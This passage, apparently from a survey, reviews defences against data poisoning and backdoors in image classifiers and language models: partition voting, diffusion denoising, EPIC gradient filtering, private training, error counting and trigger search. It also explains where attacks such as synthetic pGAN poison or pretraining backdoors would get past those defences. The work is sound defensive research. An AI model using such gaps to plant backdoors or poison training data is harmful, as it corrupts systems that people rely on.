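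Computing time was less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi trained a smaller network on each part, and training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. The vote also made a conspicuous backdoor less successful when 32 to 64 training images contained the trigger, a case its guarantee did not cover. It could do this because one poisoned image is often not enough to change a model's vote.

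General defences may not get much better than voting. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the defender uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples.

The evidence for language models comes from fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each, and had the copies vote on which tool to use. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead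 of 0.3 seconds, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Ghitu and Wicker ran separate tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with the data split into 20 parts. They poisoned 10% of the data to make the models insert a chosen subject into their answers. Voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, even though the formal guarantee with 20 parts covers at most ten changes.

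These models are small by current standards, and the guarantee does not cover pretraining. All 500 copies start from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor planted in that model, such as the one that survived Hu and colleagues' later training, could influence every vote. Splitting the pretraining data too would leave each model with a tiny fraction of the text it normally learns from.

### Removing small changes with a diffusion model

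Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, clean the training images instead of dividing them. They add random noise to every image, use a ready-made diffusion model to remove it, and train on the result. The noise masks the attacker's faint pixel changes, and the diffusion model restores a natural image without most of them.

To obtain a guarantee, the defender repeats this with fresh noise and trains many models. If a fraction p of them give the same answer, that answer is very likely to stay the same for any changes to the training images whose total size is below

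R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is a limit on the total change to the training set. The attacker can concentrate that change in one image or spread it over many, but cannot change any labels.

The budget R is only 0.77 when σ is 0.25 and 99.9% of the models agree. Changing every colour value in a single CIFAR-10 picture by 16/255, about 6% of the range, amounts to 3.48. The guarantee would therefore not cover even one picture poisoned at the strength Hong and colleagues used in their tests.

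In practice, the defence stopped attacks with 500 such pictures. When the victim fine-tuned an existing network, light noise cut the success of Shafahi and colleagues' attack from 69% to zero, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training from scratch was harder to protect:

| Noise strength σ | Gradient Matching success | Accuracy | Sleeper Agent backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 92.3% | 35% | 92.4% |
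| 0.1 | 9% | 86.5% | 17% | 86.1% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 71.9% | 8% | 73.0% |

The backdoor results are purely experimental, because the guarantee does not cover an attacker who also adds a trigger to the test image.

Fully synthetic poison probably falls outside the guarantee too, because the guarantee assumes that each poisoned picture is a slightly altered genuine one, and a GAN image made from noise has no original. If such an image replaces a genuine picture, the change is the whole difference between the two. If their colour values typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the change is 0.3 × √3,072, or about 16.6, which is more than 20 times the budget above.

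Cleaning the images with a diffusion model may not remove the harm either. A pGAN image that mixes a 3 with a 5 is harmful because of its visible shape, which the diffusion model may preserve. Denoising could only partly clean the poison that Souri and colleagues made with guided diffusion. It could erase the final pixel changes, but the generated images underneath were already designed to be close to effective poison. Hong and colleagues tested denoising only on altered photographs.

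### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

EPIC, the defence by Yang and colleagues, removes suspicious examples during training. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 passes through the data, it selects representatives from each class, up to 30% of the examples in total, so that every example's gradient is close to a representative's. It then assigns each example to its nearest representative and deletes any representative with no other examples assigned to it. It repeats this process at regular intervals.

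| Attack on CIFAR-10 | What the victim trains | Success without and with EPIC | Accuracy without and with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | Whole network | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network | 78.5% → 11.6% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature Collision | Last layer | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |

Feature Collision is Shafahi and colleagues' method, and Bullseye Polytope refines it by surrounding the target's features with several poisoned images. All four attacks make small changes to real photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get past EPIC by making effective poisoned images whose gradients cluster together, but they expect this would take too much computation to be practical.

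A generator might produce such clusters without extra effort from the attacker. pGAN trains one network to make many images that contradict the classifier in similar ways, so their gradients may also be similar, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. Dropping isolated examples could also remove unusual but genuine ones. Han and colleagues' later test suggests that it does, since EPIC deleted about 40% of the training set.

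Differentially private training keeps every example but limits its influence on the model. It shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set size and adds random noise. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it cut the success rate of the Gradient Matching attack from 45% to 2%, but the model's accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. The limit applies equally to realistic images, although the effects of many similar ones can still add up. Hong and colleagues note that the method's formal guarantee on CIFAR-10 holds only for a single altered example.

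### Counting the finished model's mistakes

A defender can also test the model on trusted examples it has not seen, without inspecting the training data. For an error-specific attack, the test has to show which classes the model confuses, because average accuracy hides the damage. pGAN's attack raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%. With 100 trusted 3s, the defender would expect about 13 of these mistakes instead of one, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

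The labels of the test examples must be correct. If the defender takes them from the poisoned collection, the model will be marked correct when it reads a 3 mislabelled "5" as a 5. The defender also needs to know how common each confusion normally is, since even an unpoisoned model may sometimes confuse digits that look alike, such as 3s and 5s. An earlier version of the model, or a small one trained only on trusted data, could provide a baseline.

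Once the check has found the confusion, the defender can run Baracaldo and colleagues' test on each source, measuring that error instead of overall accuracy.

The same counting works for subgroups, such as road signs photographed at night, if the defender picks the right subgroup and has enough examples of it. In the earlier invented case of 25 added B points, a random test set of 1,000 points would contain about five from the affected region, so expected mistakes there would rise only from 1.5 to 3.5. With 200 test points from the region, they would rise from 60 to 140.

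### Searching for backdoors and hidden preferences

Tests on ordinary examples rarely reveal a backdoor, because the trigger is absent. One kind of search therefore tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class c, the defender looks for the smallest pattern δ that makes the model assign many clean images to that class:

minimise over δ: Σ ℓ(f(x + δ; ŵ), c) + γ · size of δ,

where γ sets how strongly the search prefers small patterns. A class that needs an unusually small pattern is suspicious. But a natural feature can also act as a trigger, as Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball did, and a search for one shared pattern may miss an attack such as DSA, which gives each picture a different trigger. The search is also a poor match for pGAN's attack on 3s, which has no trigger to find.

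Audits of language models look for unwanted behaviour by questioning the model or examining its internal workings. Draganov and colleagues recommend such audits. Their direct questions caught the standard attack every time, but also raised suspicion in 30% of tests of a clean model. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned and these rates held, the questions would flag all 10 and 297 clean ones, so about 3% of the flagged models would be poisoned.
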